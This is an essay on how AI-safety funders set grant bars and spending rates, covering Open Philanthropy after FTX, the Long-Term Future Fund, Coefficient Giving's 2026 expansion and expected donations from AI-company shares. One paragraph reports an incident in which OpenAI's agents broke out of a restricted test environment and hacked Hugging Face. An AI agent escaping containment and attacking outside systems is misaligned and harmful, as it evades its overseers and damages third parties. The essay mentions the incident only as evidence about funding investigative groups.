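Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community until Karnofsky knew where to set the new bar. Staff could still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear it, particularly small ones. Open Philanthropy would also honour existing commitments and pay to prevent damaging disruption at organisations for which it was the main funder. Karnofsky expected the pause to last about a month, and it ended around the end of December.

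Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees working in the same three areas. Grantees could apply if their money had not arrived, or if they wanted to set aside what they had received to return it. The form was short, and applicants could attach what they had sent to the Future Fund. Staff said they would apply their usual standard, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that they might reject a sizeable fraction of applications.

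Some grantees wanted Open Philanthropy to insure them against clawbacks instead, which would probably have cost less than replacing their money. Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer this insurance, which might also have encouraged lawsuits, since a student backed by a rich insurer is more worth suing than one with no money. Berger later listed the programme for FTX grantees among the year's grants without giving an amount.

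### Turning a ranking into a bar

*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 30 January 2023) explains how Open Philanthropy set its new bar. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from the FTX-associated funders. Each team leader ranked their own team's grants, using rough estimates of impact and a lot of intuition, and Karnofsky merged the lists.

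Rankers were told to put one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one. That test favours large grants, because a large grant can do more good in total even if it does slightly less per dollar. Karnofsky later decided that impact per dollar would have been a better test, and suspected that most rankers had used it anyway. Staff also split some grants into parts, since the first $1 million for a project might be far more useful than the next.

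In an invented example, a funder ranks five past grants by how much good they do per dollar.

| Rank | Grant | Cost ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests for dangerous AI abilities | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Training programme, first part | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | Policy research | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | Training programme, second part | 30 | 70 |
| 5 | Conferences | 30 | 100 |

With a budget of $70 million, the funder can afford the first four grants, and a new proposal has to be at least as good as the second part of the training programme. With $40 million, it can afford only the first three, so a new proposal has to be at least as good as the policy research. The training programme loses $30 million of its $50 million even though nobody thinks any less of it.

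Suppose instead that the budget stays at $70 million, but another funder collapses and two of its grants join the list. One costs $20 million and ranks just below the AI tests, and the other costs $10 million and ranks just above the policy research. Paying for these two and the funder's own top three takes the whole $70 million, so the policy research again becomes the bar. The bar has risen as far as it did when the budget fell to $40 million, even though the funder is still spending $70 million.

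Open Philanthropy based its budget on the spend-down horizon, using the payout formula to estimate how much it could spend each year if the longtermist capital had to last 20 to 50 years. Staff assumed that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of all the capital, 30% being roughly its share of past grants. On total capital of $10 billion, for example, a 30% share and a 50-year horizon give about $165 million a year, while a 50% share and a 20-year horizon give about $400 million. Karnofsky noted that choosing between 20 and 50 years makes no huge difference to yearly spending. The choice of share makes a slightly larger difference, and Open Philanthropy was still working on what the share should be.

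Staff then divided the ranked grants into tiers, with the best in tier 1, and compared the cost of stopping at different tiers. They relied heavily on intuition and agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would fund tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate, and with the understanding that they might stop funding such grants later.

About 40% of the money in Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants over the previous 18 months had gone to grants in tier 4 or better, and about 70% to grants in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have met the new bar. A reader asked whether the weakest grant Open Philanthropy would now make did two or three times as much good as the weakest it would have made before. Karnofsky had no good answer, because longtermist grants were so hard to quantify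 that staff had only ranked them.

### Higher bar, similar spending

Karnofsky still expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder. Another reader counted 142 longtermist grants since July 2021, worth about $235 million, or about $157 million a year. If 55% of that money passed the new bar, similar grants would total about $86 million a year. To maintain its rate of spending, Open Philanthropy would need to find about $70 million a year of other grants above the bar, some of them to former Future Fund grantees. The ten largest grants accounted for $129 million, so moving one or two of them across the bar could change the percentages considerably.

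Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it would be on pace to use up the capital in about 20 years. He did not state the current spending rate, but a 20-year plan spends about 8% of the starting capital each year, so the rate was about half that, or 4%. If "roughly" covers factors from 1.75 to 2.25, the rate was between 3.6% and 4.6%.

The reader's count allows a loose check. If $157 million was 4% of the longtermist capital, that capital was about $3.9 billion. Open Philanthropy's total capital would then be between $7.8 billion and $13 billion, depending on the share for longtermist work. This is in line with public estimates of Moskovitz's fortune in 2022, which ranged from about $8 billion to roughly $16 billion.

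A rate of 4% is lower than the assumed return of 5%, so the capital would have grown. It is also lower than the 5.5% that a 50-year plan would spend. Karnofsky started low because he expected good opportunities to grow faster than the capital over the next few years, and he wanted room to fund them. In the long run he wanted to be on pace to spend the money within about 20 years, and he hoped that other funders would have arrived by then. He said that estimating the value of each grant and comparing it with that of future grants would be better in theory, but the attempts he had seen had not persuaded him to change his approach.

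Some readers thought this was far too slow for a funder worried about AI. One asked why Open Philanthropy did not at least consider spending its AI money within five to ten years, given that many people's AI timelines had shortened. Another objected to planning 50 years of AI safety research if AGI might arrive in 20.

Karnofsky replied that even someone whose median date for transformative AI was well under 20 years away might not want to spend everything by then. He said money could be especially useful in a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when donors would understand the situation much better, and that a 10% to 25% chance of longer timelines was also some reason to hold money back. He agreed that faster spending would be justified if the grants below the bar were good enough, but after looking over the ranking he didn't think they were.

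His best argument is probably the quality of the available grants, since it relies on real proposals and doesn't need a forecast. It explains why Open Philanthropy would not lower its bar that winter. It is a weaker defence of the 4% rate over several years, because a funder with more staff might find or create better proposals. Outsiders also couldn't judge the argument because they couldn't see the ranking.

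### The secret tiers

Karnofsky said he couldn't give much public detail about the bar because it was defined by comparison with specific grants. A grantmaker who knew a few tier 4 grants well could apply the bar, but it would mean little to anyone else.

A reader connected with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, asked him to publish the full list. The reader wrote that founders of a global health charity could find out what GiveWell would fund, but founders in biosecurity had to guess, and the uncertainty put some of them off. Other funders could also use the tiers to find good projects that Open Philanthropy had missed. The reader had recently criticised the Long-Term Future Fund for ignoring policy work, which led some other funders to look into the area. The criticism was possible only because the fund published its grants and evaluations.

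Other readers defended the secrecy. They argued that people would treat a tier as a grade for the whole organisation, although staff had assessed only one grant, often with information that outsiders did not have. Staff had also made the ranking quickly to find a cut-off, so they had little reason to separate tier 1 from tier 2 carefully. One reader estimated that Open Philanthropy would have to ask 100 to 120 grantees for permission, and that many would want to dispute their tier first. People from Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, two organisations in the field, said they were happy for their tiers to be public. Someone from the Atlas Fellowship also offered to make its tier public, but withdrew the offer after deciding that readers would misinterpret the tiers.

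Several readers suggested telling each grantee its own tier in private. This would have avoided most of the objections and especially helped organisations in tier 5, whose next grant was now in doubt. Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to end more grants than usual, though it generally tried to give organisations time to plan. One reader believed that Open Philanthropy did not tell grantees their tiers.

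### The shortage of 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12 million in 2022, and Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of its funding. By summer 2023, the fund was giving out more each month than it received, even though its managers had raised their own funding bar twice since FTX collapsed.

In August 2023, Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, appealed for donations. The fund wanted to grant $1 million a month, an amount based on where its chair, Asya Bergal, thought the funding bar should be after November 2022. Six months of grants and a share of running costs came to $6.2 million. Individuals were likely to give about $700,000, and Open Philanthropy had promised to add $2 for every $1 they gave, for a total of $2.1 million. That left a shortfall of $4.1 million, about two-thirds of the budget.

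Lawrence Chan, who had evaluated a batch of AI safety applications for the fund, wanted to accept between a third and a half of them, but the fund was on track to accept far fewer. Many applicants had just finished the MATS training programme and needed money to continue the research they had started there. Oliver Habryka, another manager, thought these applications were better than usual and couldn't wait. The shortage therefore affected new researchers who, without a grant, might have had to find a different job.

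Small projects can sometimes scale down their work if they get less money than they asked for. An organiser proposed that EA Funds offer promising applicants a third of their budget instead of rejecting them. Caleb Parikh (2023) replied in *EA Funds organisational update* that the managers did adjust budgets, but did not want to make offers that people would rather refuse yet felt unable to turn down.

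The appeal worked fairly quickly. By 13 September the Long-Term Future Fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and Linch no longer thought it would be very short of money over the next six months. By 21 December, donors had used up Open Philanthropy's full $3.5 million match. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in the effective altruism community, had used only $1.3 million of an identical offer.

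### Depending on one donor

After the collapse, *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding* warned that some organisations that recruit new donors relied on a single funder, Open Philanthropy. These organisations were valuable partly because they might find the next large donor, so losing them would have made the whole movement more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

EA Funds was closely tied to Open Philanthropy too. The chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund both worked there, and their supervisor, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that ran the funds. An applicant rejected by Open Philanthropy could therefore apply to a supposedly separate fund and find another Open Philanthropy employee in charge.

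Both organisations wanted to change this. Parikh announced that the two chairs would step down and that the 2:1 match would replace Open Philanthropy's fixed grants for six months. He hoped small projects would rely less on one funder and people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Zabel said the match was meant to increase the influence of donors outside Open Philanthropy, and that people shouldn't necessarily read it as a strong endorsement of the funds. The match excluded the largest other donors because she did not want the funds to depend more on them either.

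Open Philanthropy matched each outside dollar with two of its own, up to a limit, so other donors largely decided how much the Long-Term Future Fund received. Under the old arrangement, a new donation might have led Open Philanthropy to give less. Open Philanthropy still supplied two-thirds of the matched money, a larger share than the 40% it had given the fund in 2022.

Moskovitz's money has continued to reach similar projects by other routes. When the managers closed the fund in 2026, they planned to distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining balance mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round. *Closing the LTFF* lists Tallinn and Moskovitz among the donors to the first Lightcone Commons round, which was expected to give away $15 million to $25 million.

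## Raising AI safety spending and hiring, 2023 to 2026

Karnofsky's plan of January 2023 left room for longtermist spending to roughly double, but Open Philanthropy was slow to increase its spending on technical AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) concedes that advances in AI had made safety research more worthwhile, that the funder had been slow to respond, and that it was now "playing catch-up".

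Coefficient Giving caught up quickly, committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year. It had committed $352 million in August, about as much as in all of 2025.

### What the totals count

Other totals for the same funder are in circulation, and they cover different sets of grants.

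| What the total covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| The technical AI safety team only | $46 million | $157 million | not given |
| Public grants from two of Coefficient's funds | not given | $400 million | $1 billion |

The first row is the best guide to growth because Coefficient counted all three years itself, on the same basis. The second row comes from its March 2026 letter and leaves out the teams that work on security and train new people. The third row is from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which added up published grants from Coefficient's main AI fund and its fund for other opportunities in global catastrophic risks. That total probably includes some policy work that the first row leaves out.

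A figure of about $46 million for 2023 is much less useful. Longterm Wiki, a machine-made reference site, lists it under "Total Funding Raised" without explaining what it covers. The technical team gave the same amount in 2024, so the site may have attached the wrong year and label. The figure can't be Open Philanthropy's total giving for 2023, which was more than $750 million. Comparing it with the $1 billion for 2026 would suggest that AI safety giving grew 22-fold in three years, while the first row of the table shows sixfold growth in two years.

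Even sixfold may overstate how much faster grantees are spending, because it measures commitments, some of which cover several years. Two of the 2026 grants described below total $138 million, but one covers two years and the other three. If Coefficient pays them in equal yearly amounts, grantees receive about $58 million in the first year, or 42% of the total. Coefficient hasn't published the average length of its grants, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase comes from longer grants.

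Berger's total for all causes is hard to reconcile with these numbers. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports his figure of $2 billion for all of 2026, about half of it for GiveWell's recommendations. But $1 billion for GiveWell, $1 billion for AI safety and the $150 million that Coefficient had already committed to biosecurity add up to $2.15 billion, before any grants for farm animals, science or economic growth. Berger may have been counting payments instead of commitments, or rounding down.

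### The spending rate

Good Ventures' assets have no reliable public figure, so outsiders can't confidently calculate its spending rate. Open Philanthropy and Coefficient have published only how the assets changed. Open Philanthropy reported in its review of 2023 that they had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss, which put them at about 75% of their peak. Coefficient later reported a rise of about 50% between the end of 2023 and late 2025. Together, these changes put the assets in late 2025 at about 110% of their earlier peak, or about 100% if one starts from the October 2023 statement that they were down a third.

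So the capital was roughly back to its level at the end of 2021, while AI safety commitments had grown from $80 million in 2021, by Cook and Corlouer's count, to $351 million. The share of capital going to AI safety had therefore risen about fourfold, though Cook and Corlouer may have counted a narrower set of grants. The share must have risen again in 2026 unless the capital also nearly tripled.

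Press estimates of wealth allow only a very rough guess at the share of capital being committed. Fortune's two figures from 2025, $10 billion and $20 billion, would make AI safety commitments 1.8% to 3.5% of capital in 2025 and 5% to 10% in 2026. Berger's $2 billion for all causes would be 10% to 20%, compared with 8% for a donor who plans to give everything away in level amounts over 20 years. I wouldn't put much weight on these percentages, because the couple's wealth may have changed a lot since Fortune's article, other donors supplied more than $200 million of Coefficient's giving in 2025, and the GiveWell money is a one-off.

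### Shorter timelines

Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient's president, took charge of its AI safety and biosecurity grants in early 2025. In the September 2026 statement, she gave two main reasons for speeding up. The first was that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. Her timelines had shortened because of progress in AI abilities, AI systems that write software with little help, the revenue growth of AI companies, and her daily use of the technology. She was still uncertain, and thought most of Coefficient's AI work was worth doing even if timelines were long.

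Berger had started out more sceptical but had moved in the same direction. In the March letter he wrote that for several years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, and that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. He added in a footnote that financial bubbles also form because people expect a trend to continue on the grounds that it has continued so far.

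Neither Berger nor Oehlsen derived a spending rate from a forecast. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would put their time into new organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. Six months later, the total was on course to triple. Oehlsen wrote that moving money was not the goal, and that Coefficient would keep growing as long as it found opportunities worth funding. On this description, the yearly total results from many separate grant decisions, and nobody chose it in advance.

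Grant opportunities had also improved. Berger explained that by early 2025, better AI systems had made experiments in AI safety more practical. Researchers now lacked money and colleagues more than promising methods. The technical team published a detailed request for proposals and more than tripled its giving that year, across more than 200 grants. This reason for spending more applies even to a funder with very long timelines, although missing good grants matters more when timelines are short.

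### Why organisations need calendar time

Oehlsen's second reason was that a wave of new donors might arrive, many of them with money from AI companies. She did not know how much they would give or when. Coefficient wanted AI safety organisations to be large and stable enough to use the money well by the time they arrived. She argued that money the organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

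Suppose a good research group has 10 people and can at most double in size each year, since every new researcher needs an experienced colleague to work with. The table shows the group's size if a donor starts paying for growth in 2026 or waits until 2028.

| Year | Growth funded from 2026 | Growth funded from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 10 |
| 2027 | 20 | 10 |
| 2028 | 40 | 10 |
| 2029 | 80 | 20 |

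At a 7% return, waiting two years gives the donor 14% more money. But by 2029 the group is a quarter of the size it could have been, and no amount of money can close that gap within the year. If new donors then offer enough to employ 150 people, the larger group can reach that size within a year, while the smaller one can reach only 40.

By the end of 2029, the donor who starts early has paid for 150 person-years of work, compared with 50 for the donor who waits. The donor who waits still has the money for the other 100, but lacks a group that can spend it. Waiting is therefore a large disadvantage if AGI is close or if much more money is coming, and a fairly small one otherwise. The disadvantage also depends on how fast the group can grow. If it grows 20% a year instead of 100%, a two-year head start leaves it only 44% larger. If the group can't find good people at any speed, early money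 achieves very little.

The argument also supports promising money early more than paying it early, because a group can begin recruiting once it has a firm three-year commitment, even if most of the money arrives later.

Politics gives a separate reason for the same conclusion. *We need unhobbled donors*, an appeal for bolder funders that appeared a few months before the 2026 midterm elections, argues that a 2026 dollar can buy things that a 2028 dollar can't. Candidates and officials were still forming their positions on AI, and money that came after they had done so would change less. This argument applies to campaigns and some policy work, but less to laboratory research, which doesn't depend on election dates.

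An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence that organisations have to exist before anyone needs them. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two nonprofits to investigate: METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it. TNW reported that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers. A donor who decided in July to fund such a team could not have had one ready in time. However, Coefficient chose this example because it turned out well, and a single investigation doesn't show that doubling a group's budget doubles what it can do.

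### Staff time as the limit

By 2026, money was no longer the main limit. Coefficient described itself in September as "capacity-constrained" and named staff time as the main thing preventing it from doing more. Open Philanthropy had faced the same limit in 2016, when its budget went unspent.

By the end of 2023 Open Philanthropy had about 110 staff, more than twice as many as two years before, and had nearly doubled its yearly giving to over $750 million. That is about $7 million per employee, including those who don't make grants. In March 2026 Coefficient planned to hire about 70 more people within the year. By the summer it was advertising for recruiters, including people to find candidates and manage hiring rounds. It had also brought in Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, to lead its work on American AI policy.

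The *Bulletin* estimates that 70 people at Coefficient work on AI safety. If they commit $1 billion in 2026, that is about $14 million each. Hiring more people is difficult because the best candidates can work on safety at an AI company, where some could earn millions of dollars a year and expect to do about as much good. Coefficient has said it won't match that pay, though it was considering raises. In 2025 it also lost three of its longest-serving AI strategy researchers, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Berger wanted more people who could turn such research into plans for grants, and called rebuilding a research team a potential priority for 2026.

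Existing staff also have to spend time interviewing and training new hires, so a hiring drive may at first reduce the number of grants.

The limit is partly Coefficient's own choice. Berger wrote in March that he wanted to keep "our relatively light staffing ratio", and was proud that Coefficient made more grants and moved more money per employee than most foundations of its size. A small staff makes sense when money is scarce, because salaries come out of the same fortune as grants, but it is harder to defend when good proposals are waiting for someone to read them. If an extra grantmaker cost $500,000 a year in pay and support and placed $14 million in grants, the cost would be under 4% of the money placed. The hire would be worthwhile if those grants did even slightly more good than the same money would have done later. The main difficulty is finding people with good enough judgement.

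### Getting more from each grantmaker

A funder's yearly total is the number of grantmakers, times the number of grants each one makes, times the average size of a grant. Coefficient has tried to raise all three. To get from $351 million to $1 billion, it has to multiply its total by 2.85, which it could do with 40% more grantmakers, each making 40% more grants, and with the average grant 45% larger.

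Coefficient shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar, so that each person could make more grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so decisions happen closer to the people who know the project. The technical team had already simplified approvals for its 2025 request for proposals, and other teams considered doing the same. In one case, Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman wants to found an institute that brings top mathematicians into AI safety. Staff also use AI tools to draft grant write-ups and estimate cost-effectiveness.

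Larger grants save even more time. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for catastrophic risks came in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Its staff now encourage strong grantees to ask for more money, including for computing power and for salaries that can compete with those at AI companies.

A funder can also hand decisions to others, as the Future Fund did with its regrantors. Coefficient does this in what it sees as special cases, such as GiveWell, but Berger pointed out that moving grantmakers from a funder's payroll to a grantee's doesn't necessarily make anything more efficient.

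None of this helps if there are too few organisations to fund. To help create more, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* in September 2026, a public call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives to tackle important problems for which nobody has taken responsibility. Oehlsen was especially interested in founders who were working at the leading AI companies. The call was still open as of Coefficient's latest update, so it is too early to judge the project by its results.

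Starting organisations takes far more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than expanding existing ones, at least at first. Berger wrote that many of Coefficient's best grants were far above the funding bar, but only after someone had recruited a founder or largely built the organisation. This is a problem for any method that ranks available proposals, because there is no proposal to rank until the grantmaker finds a founder.

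### The Resolution grant

Resolution is the clearest case of the new approach. This nonprofit, launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its other founders came from the same institute and from Timaeus, a small research nonprofit. The founders want developers to have good reasons to expect a superintelligent system to be safe before training it. They plan to develop those reasons through mathematical theory and experiments, relying heavily on AI to do the research.

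At the launch, Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient granted it $160 million. This was Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, and slightly more than its technical team gave in all of 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

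Coefficient may spend less than the grant's headline figure of $160 million. Resolution is guaranteed $108 million, which includes a small budget for regranting to other alignment researchers and to shared services. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. If Resolution had a 60% chance of receiving the full $52 million and otherwise received none of it, Coefficient should expect to pay about $139 million in total.

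Splitting a grant this way protects the funder against slow growth. If Irving can recruit only 25 people, Coefficient can keep the $52 million for something else. The split gives less protection against poor research, since a group could hire 80 excellent people, use all the computing power it asked for, and still learn nothing useful about alignment. The published conditions concern Resolution's needs rather than its findings. That may be unavoidable when research could take years to produce results, but it means Coefficient had to make the hardest judgement, whether the research was promising enough to fund, when it committed the first $108 million.

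Resolution is making several research bets at once and has written that all of them could fail. If the early work succeeds, it wants to be ready to raise at least ten times as much, or $1 billion. That is as much as Coefficient expects to commit to all its AI safety grantees in 2026, so Resolution's larger plan depends on the new donors arriving.

Redwood and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, were existing grantees that asked for more funding. Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Less than a year later, Coefficient's staff recommended giving it more than $70 million over two years. They recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch, more than double what it had received over the previous four. That would raise Epoch's annual funding from less than $8.5 million to about $23 million, which fits its plan to roughly triple its capacity. These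 two grants seem safer to me than the one to Resolution because Coefficient could check both groups' track records, though neither group's research record shows whether it can manage threefold growth.

### Where larger and faster grants can go wrong

Grants made quickly are usually better kept small. Suppose two more weeks of investigation per grant would reveal one grant in 20 to be worthless. For a $2 million grant, the extra work would save $100,000 on average. In the same two weeks, a grantmaker who places $14 million a year could place about $570,000 elsewhere. If those grants do 20% more good than saving the money, the gain is worth about $114,000, so skipping the extra work is slightly better. For a $100 million grant, the extra work would save $5 million on average, so skipping it would be a serious mistake.

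Faster approvals therefore make sense for ordinary grants. The case is weaker for the largest, whose approval Coefficient has also sped up. Six weeks is a reasonable time to examine one organisation, and people in the field had known Irving's work for years, but a second opinion from someone outside the team would still cost almost nothing compared with $160 million.

Large budgets can also raise prices more than they raise output. For example, a group might spend $10 million a year on 40 people at $250,000 each. If a funder doubled the group's budget and encouraged it to pay competitively, it might end up with 50 people at $400,000 each. Its spending would double, but its staff would grow by only 25%. The higher pay may be worth it if it keeps good researchers from leaving for AI companies. If it mostly attracts researchers from other nonprofits, the field is paying more for the same people.

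Resolution acknowledged this danger. Experienced researchers who could help found organisations are already scarce, and Resolution may be competing with other organisations for them. It also doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, so they may have fewer opportunities. If senior people move into a few large organisations this way, the field could later be short of new senior people, the opposite of what the calendar-time argument is meant to achieve.

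Some groups can't handle a rapid increase in funding. One commenter on Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 knew of several AI safety projects that had tried to grow too fast. Shrinking is also painful for a group that has doubled its staff, so its funder may feel obliged to keep paying after the case for the grant has weakened.

Resolution also depends on one donor. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving told other donors that it could usually offer them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar in AI safety, partly because some groups can't take Good Ventures' money or need a wider mix of donors. It wrote that many of its top grantees wanted less than half of their money to come from any single source. Less than a year later, it became Resolution's only funder. Resolution intends to find others once it has results, but until then it could close if Tuna and Moskovitz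 changed their minds.

A failure would be hard to see in the yearly totals, because a bad grant counts for as much as a good one. Some signs would be visible from outside:

- By the middle of 2028, Resolution has far fewer than 40 staff, or most of its staff came from other AI safety groups.
- Grantees' budgets grow several times faster than their headcount or their use of computing power.
- New donors arrive and decline to fund the organisations that Coefficient enlarged for them.

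Research results are the most important test and the hardest to interpret. Resolution would consider strong evidence that alignment is difficult a useful finding, so not finding a solution wouldn't prove that the grant failed. It would be more worrying if, after several years, neither AI companies nor other researchers had changed anything because of Resolution's work.

Coefficient could learn more by picking 50 fast approvals at random a year later, investigating them by the old method, and counting how many it would have rejected. If it would have rejected only two or three, the faster process would look well worth it, but 15 would be a lot to accept for the staff time saved. Coefficient hasn't announced a check of this kind.

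### The smaller funds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also grown, but less steeply. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives an expected total of $34.92 million for 2025, all from Tallinn. For 2026, the fund estimated $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds, which suggested no real change of pace. But the main round, which Moskovitz joined, came to $63.64 million, 82% more than the expected total for 2025. So the fund's largest increase came from a second donor, not from a new view of how fast Tallinn should spend.

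The fund also decides more slowly than Coefficient now does. In 2026, applications closed between April and July, and recommendations were due between September and November. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win a "speculation grant", a smaller award meant to arrive before the main round. Twelve assessors took part in 2025. Several people therefore review proposals that might need only two reviewers at Coefficient, and applicants wait months as a result.

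Adding a second funder doesn't always give a project more money. In a comment on Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, a reader relayed the account of an applicant whose project had applied there and then received $200,000 in speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy agreed to fund the smaller version of the project's budget, minus the $200,000. It had not broken any promise, and the applicant found the decision understandable, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money had in effect freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy's own priorities. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that it was generally not good to offset another funder's money in full after agreeing to a grant. If the practice is common, a smaller fund that speeds up its spending may mostly be saving a larger one money.

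By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the field's main sources of small grants, gave less. The *Bulletin* puts its recent giving at about $3 million a year, a quarter of what it paid out in 2022, but this is a guess because the fund had not published a payout report for a long time. The fund had one staff member and was warning applicants of delays before it closed in the summer of 2026. It closed partly because its managers had other work they valued more, at a time when the field had more money than ever.

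Lightcone Commons, which takes on part of that role, tries to solve the staffing problem with fees. Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, and 2 percentage points of that go to the outside evaluators whose recommendations they follow, so an evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000. Donors can see nearly all the evaluations before committing money, and the platform aims to run four rounds a year. The fee should attract people who would not work for a nonprofit salary. But because it depends on how much money evaluators direct, they earn the same 2% on a bad grant as on a good one until donors notice the difference.

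## How much to hold back when more money is expected

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* puts its valuation at the listing at $1.5 trillion. Coefficient Giving had already sped up its grants, partly because it expected new donors from AI companies. An older funder's savings will be small beside those donors' money if they arrive, but could be much of the money left for AI safety if AI shares crash first.

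### From pledges to grants

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Forbes estimated earlier in 2026 that each held just over 1.8% of the company. At the listing valuation, that would make the pledges worth about $150 billion, before any dilution from new shares. In January, they were worth about $21 billion.

Anthropic has separately pledged 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the shares will go to a wholly owned Anthropic subsidiary, which can give money to nonprofits or directly to groups of people. Anthropic said the money might be used to address AI's effects on jobs, and that much of its safety research would continue inside the company. Independent safety groups may therefore get little of this money.

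The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, while Nan Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) values it at about $220 billion. The first figure implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion and the second about $850 billion, so Olson probably used an older valuation.

None of these sums is available to spend yet, because a founder who has pledged shares must still sell or donate them, and insiders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell. Anthropic's shares have a market price, which FTX's never had, but selling a large stake quickly would push that price down.

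Even donated shares may not reach a grantee for years. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them the full tax deduction when they put money in and sets no deadline for granting it. In a July 2026 conversation in Asterisk, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said wealth advisers were marketing these accounts to newly rich Anthropic employees. Berger was less worried because, as he understood it, such funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich replied that the average includes accounts that pay out nothing for decades.

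The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, or about 0.5% of its $220 billion stake.

### Where the $40 billion comes from

Berger's projection of $40 billion a year in new giving depends on an assumed spending rate and is not a forecast. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said that giving would reach "$40-ish billion" a year if the new donors spent 10% of their assets annually, as Ransohoff had assumed.

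Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, published her estimate in May. She put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. The foundation accounts for $220 billion of that, leaving about $150 billion for the people at Anthropic. Ten percent of the total is $37 billion a year. Anthropic announced its 5% pledge in October, so the estimate doesn't include it.

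TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* notes that Ransohoff's figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors spent faster. With $740 billion in assets, donors would have to spend about 13.5% a year to reach $100 billion.

Berger told Asterisk that 10% was "not a crazy assumption" but that both the assets and the rate were highly uncertain. Reich pointed out that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. His rate is a share of all their wealth, while Ransohoff's is a share of money they already mean to give away, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, a donor can postpone a pledge almost indefinitely. Reich also said that people who expect AGI within ten years, and great abundance after it, should want to give before then, which would make the rate higher.

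Nobody knows how much of this would go to AI safety. The table assumes 5%, purely for illustration.

| Share of the $370 billion spent each year | All causes | AI safety, at 5% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion | $280 million |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $930 million |
| 10% | $37 billion | $1.9 billion |

Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. The new donors would add about a quarter to that in the top row and nearly triple it in the bottom row. A funder that plans around the $40 billion figure is in effect assuming the bottom row.

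### The case for spending at once

Berger advises donors who already have cash to spend faster. They can fund the best projects that lack money today, and there may be fewer such projects once the new donors start giving.

Open Philanthropy's staff assumed roughly logarithmic returns for research and advocacy. Under that assumption, if AI safety funding triples by 2028, the last dollar then will do a third as much good as the last dollar now. A donor who waits would have to triple the money in two years, a return of 73% a year, to do as much good as by giving now.

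This assumes that the new donors will come and fund much the same things. Berger expects well under half of their money to follow the advice of organisations like his. People whose fortunes are in Anthropic shares may also be reluctant to pay for campaigns to slow Anthropic down. An older funder that cares about such campaigns can't count on newcomers to take over funding them, so it has more reason to save for them than for, say, technical research.

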